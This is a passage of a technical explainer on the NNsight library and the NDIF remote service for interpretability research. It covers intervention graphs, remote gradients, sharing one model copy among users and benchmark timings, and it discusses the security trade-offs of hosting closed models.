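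The main working example is the NNsight library and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric), a service that runs NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the service as free for researchers and lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the available models. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists models with up to 405 billion parameters.

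Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the system because interpretability research hadn't kept up with more capable models. They recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. More capable open models were available by then, so they suspect that engineering barriers explain part of the gap. Even with remote access, researchers would still have reasons to study small models, such as the wider choice of ready-made tools like trained sparse autoencoders.

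### Recording an experiment as a graph

In the 2024 design, the researcher opens a context block, the indented Python code under a line such as `with model.trace(prompt):`. NNsight records the operations in the block as an intervention graph, then runs that graph with the model once the block ends.

The model's own computation is also a graph. Some of its nodes are values, such as an activation, and others are operations that turn values into new values. The researcher's code forms a second graph of the same kind, and two types of edge join it to the model's:

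- A getter carries a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations.
- A setter carries a value from the researcher's graph into one of the model's operations.

Computing a probe's score needs only a getter. Doubling a layer's output and putting it back needs a getter and a setter.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle, because an operation in a cycle would need its own result as an input. For example, a researcher can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 10, since layer 20 depends on layer 10. If a getter connects model value v to the researcher's operation a′, and a setter connects the researcher's value v′ to model operation a, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues forbid any path from a to v through the model and any path from v′ to a′ through the researcher's graph.

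This rule makes sense only if the server applies it to each connected edit separately. Otherwise it would forbid the paper's own example, which changes three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and then reads the final output. Setting those neurons to 10 on the prompt "The truth is the" makes the model answer with something like "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code in NNsight and six with PyTorch's hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model runs.

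NNsight wraps all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, so a graph can include the entropy of a prediction, the cosine similarity of two activations or a whole neural network. It saves the graph as JSON, which the researcher can store, share or send to a server. NNsight can also test the operations on fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no contents. This catches a probe of the wrong length before the request leaves the researcher's machine.

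### From graphs to running code

Before version 0.5, NNsight recorded the researcher's code as a graph when the activations didn't exist yet, so an ordinary `if` statement couldn't test their values. It now runs the code directly. According to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, NNsight extracts the code from the tracing block and runs it in a worker thread, a separate line of execution alongside the model. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread pauses until the forward pass reaches that layer. The code then receives the real tensor, and the model waits until the thread requests another value or finishes.

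In one request, a researcher can find the first token where a feature becomes active and differentiate a probe's score at that token. A restricted language without conditions would need two requests. Debugging is also easier because the code can print any value, and NDIF returns the printed text as log messages.

The code has to access layers in the order the model runs them. If it accesses layer 5 and then layer 2, it fails because the model has already run layer 2. Much like the rule against cycles, this prevents a researcher from using a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run. The researcher can use that value in a second run instead, and a feature called a session groups several runs into one request, so they wait in the queue only once.

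In January 2026, NNsight also began sending source code to the server instead of bytecode (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026). Bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python executes, varies between Python versions. With the change, a researcher with Python 3.10 can use a server with Python 3.11. Researchers can also send their own modules with a request. The same update added a tool that compares the packages installed on the researcher's machine and the server, because the same source code can behave differently with another version of PyTorch.

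### One gradient from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama 3.1 8B's preference for " Paris" over " Lyon" depends on the residual stream halfway through the model. In the current syntax, with `paris` and `lyon` as the two token IDs, the experiment might look like this:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[15].output
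    h.requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
    diff = logits[paris] - logits[lyon]
    with diff.backward():
        grad = h.grad.save()
```

1. The server starts the forward pass. After the sixteenth of the model's 32 layers, the code receives the residual stream, `h`.
2. The code waits for the logits, then computes the logit difference on the server.
3. `diff.backward()` starts the backward pass. Inside this inner block, the code can read gradients but can't request more activations. If it reads several gradients, it must start with the one closest to the output.
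4. The server returns `grad`, the only value the researcher marked with `save()`.

For a probe, the researcher would read the input embeddings first and then the probe's layer. They would replace `diff` with the probe's score and save the gradient at the embeddings. The request would include the probe's weights.

The researcher can also reduce the results before downloading them. On a 1,000-token prompt, the gradient at one layer of this model takes about 8 MB, so the gradients at all 32 layers take 262 MB. For attribution patching, the server can compute the final scores and return one number per layer and position, which is about 128 KB in total.

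Tracing helps even more in experiments with many steps. For example, a gradient-guided prompt search could run its whole loop in one session instead of sending hundreds of requests that each depend on the last. For experiments that differentiate many objectives on the same prompt, NDIF's *nnsight best practices* recommends a setting that keeps the forward pass in memory, so the server doesn't repeat it before every backward pass.

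NNsight also lets a researcher change the backward pass by overwriting a gradient before it continues towards the input, and it can reach individual operations inside a layer. Attribution graphs require attention patterns to be held constant, which a researcher could do by replacing each pattern with a copy that PyTorch doesn't differentiate through. This works only if the model's code computes the pattern as a separate step, and fast attention routines often don't.

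Sources disagree about whether gradients work in remote runs. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, says they don't. But NNsight's official PyPI page, for a version released in November 2026, gives a gradient example and states that the same trace will run on NDIF with `remote=True`. NDIF also added a "Gradients Remotely" section to its technical guide in January 2026, separate from the section on limitations.

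Remote gradients therefore very probably work in the current version, although the remote example on PyPI only reads an activation. The warning may date from an older version of the library, since Smithery's example calls `backward()` as a plain statement instead of opening a block.

### Sharing one copy of a model

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at two bytes each. A researcher would need at least six H200 GPUs, one of the two types that NDIF's *The Fabric* lists, to hold them. Ten researchers with separate copies would need at least 60. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and adds each researcher's computation to it for the length of a request, which can be a fraction of a second. Requests for the same model wait in a queue.

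A model this large has to be split across many GPUs, but the researcher's code doesn't have to account for that. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues send the whole experiment to every part of the model. When NNsight runs on vLLM, a system for serving language models quickly, the GPUs first combine their pieces of an activation. Each GPU then runs the researcher's code on the full activation and keeps its own piece of the result.

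Anthropic's internal research system, Garçon, let users attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this made it unsafe for users to share a model, so each user needed a separate copy.

They gave three reasons why sharing was safe on NDIF. An intervention changes only the current run and leaves the original model intact. Users work with a copy of the parameters and can't access the originals. And users can run only models they have permission to download from Hugging Face, where most open-weight models are published.

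The graph format also made requests easier to check. A server can read a JSON graph without running it, check every operation against the list of 217, and reject a getter that reads from a forbidden place. This would still be harder than checking a language with five operations. The server would also have needed a time limit, because NNsight supported training loops.

Submitting source code removes much of that advantage. It is easier for a person to read than bytecode, but a server can't reliably check unrestricted Python before running it. NDIF now runs researchers' Python on a shared model, which is close to the arrangement in Garçon that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered unsafe. NDIF's safety therefore depends more on how well the server contains the code and on who is allowed to submit it.

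NDIF requires an API key and limits its publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. These users create accounts through CILogin, a login service for research institutions. NDIF's technical guide has a section called "Python Module Whitelist", which suggests that submitted code can import only approved packages. An import list isn't enough by itself, because code can escape through an approved package, as Agenta showed.

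NDIF can tolerate more risk than a company with a closed model, because anyone can already download most of the weights it hosts. An attacker might crash the service, interfere with another user's results or misuse the machines, but would gain little by stealing the weights.

### How fast remote experiments run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first tested NNsight without the remote service, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed loading a model and then running the activation-patching task from the Petals comparison. The table compares NNsight's results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of three other libraries for studying a model's internals.

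| Library | Loading the model (seconds) | Activation patching (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.33 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.34 |

NNsight's flexibility added almost nothing to the running time. TransformerLens took longer to load, probably because it converts every model's weights to a standard format. The results for Gemma 7B were similar. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens also took almost three times as long as the others to run the patching.

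They then compared local and remote runs, using OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on the same kind of hardware. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF had already loaded the models. Sending the experiment and receiving the results added a roughly constant delay to remote runs. Remote runs were faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

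This advantage presumably comes mainly from skipping the loading step, since a constant delay can't make patching faster on identical hardware. A researcher who loads an 8-billion-parameter model once and runs a hundred experiments spends only about 0.06 seconds per experiment on loading. For them, the main benefit of NDIF is access to models too large for their own machines. Activation patching has no backward pass, so these timings don't measure the speed of remote gradients.

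### Could a company use this for a closed model?

NDIF doesn't host closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They argue that companies could adopt their design while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to do so. Their argument concerns intervention graphs and is harder to defend for a service that runs source code.

Some of NNsight's ordinary features would leak a closed model's weights. For example, a researcher can apply one of the model's layers to any tensor, which is useful for seeing what token an intermediate activation would predict. If the tensor is an identity matrix, a layer that only multiplies by a weight matrix returns that matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B, one call would return the matrix that produces the logits, about 1 GB of weights. A company would have to block direct access to the weights and also disable this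 feature or restrict the tensors it accepts.

Limits on output would help against theft, and tracing makes them more practical because the server can return only the final result. A limit of 1 MB per request would allow the 128 KB of attribution scores, but stealing a 1 GB matrix would take about a thousand requests. The limit would have to cover printed text and error messages too.

The company could also run the researcher's code on an isolated machine in the same data centre. The worker thread already waits for each activation, so in principle the activation could arrive over a fast internal network. For a 1,000-token text, replacing the residual stream after every layer of an 80-layer model takes 42 seconds of transfer at 1 gigabit per second, but would take 0.4 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

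Keeping the architecture secret would be harder. Before sending a request, NNsight normally builds a version of the model on the researcher's machine with the full structure but no weights. The researcher can print it to see every module's name, and can use another feature to display the code inside a module. A company could instead publish a simpler outline that shows only a few points in the residual stream under neutral labels. NDIF's guide to best practices uses standard names such as `layers_output[1]`, so researchers can already work without each model's own module names. They would still need to know the length of the activations to write a probe.

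The company would also see the researcher's source code. This makes a request easier to review than a list of unexplained coefficients, but it could expose an evaluator's secret deception probe. In Fiotto-Kaufman's design of the remote system, the server can pause and have the researcher's machine run part of the experiment. An evaluator could then compute the probe's score privately and return only the number. But to differentiate the score, they would also have to return its gradient at the probe's layer, which would reveal a linear probe.
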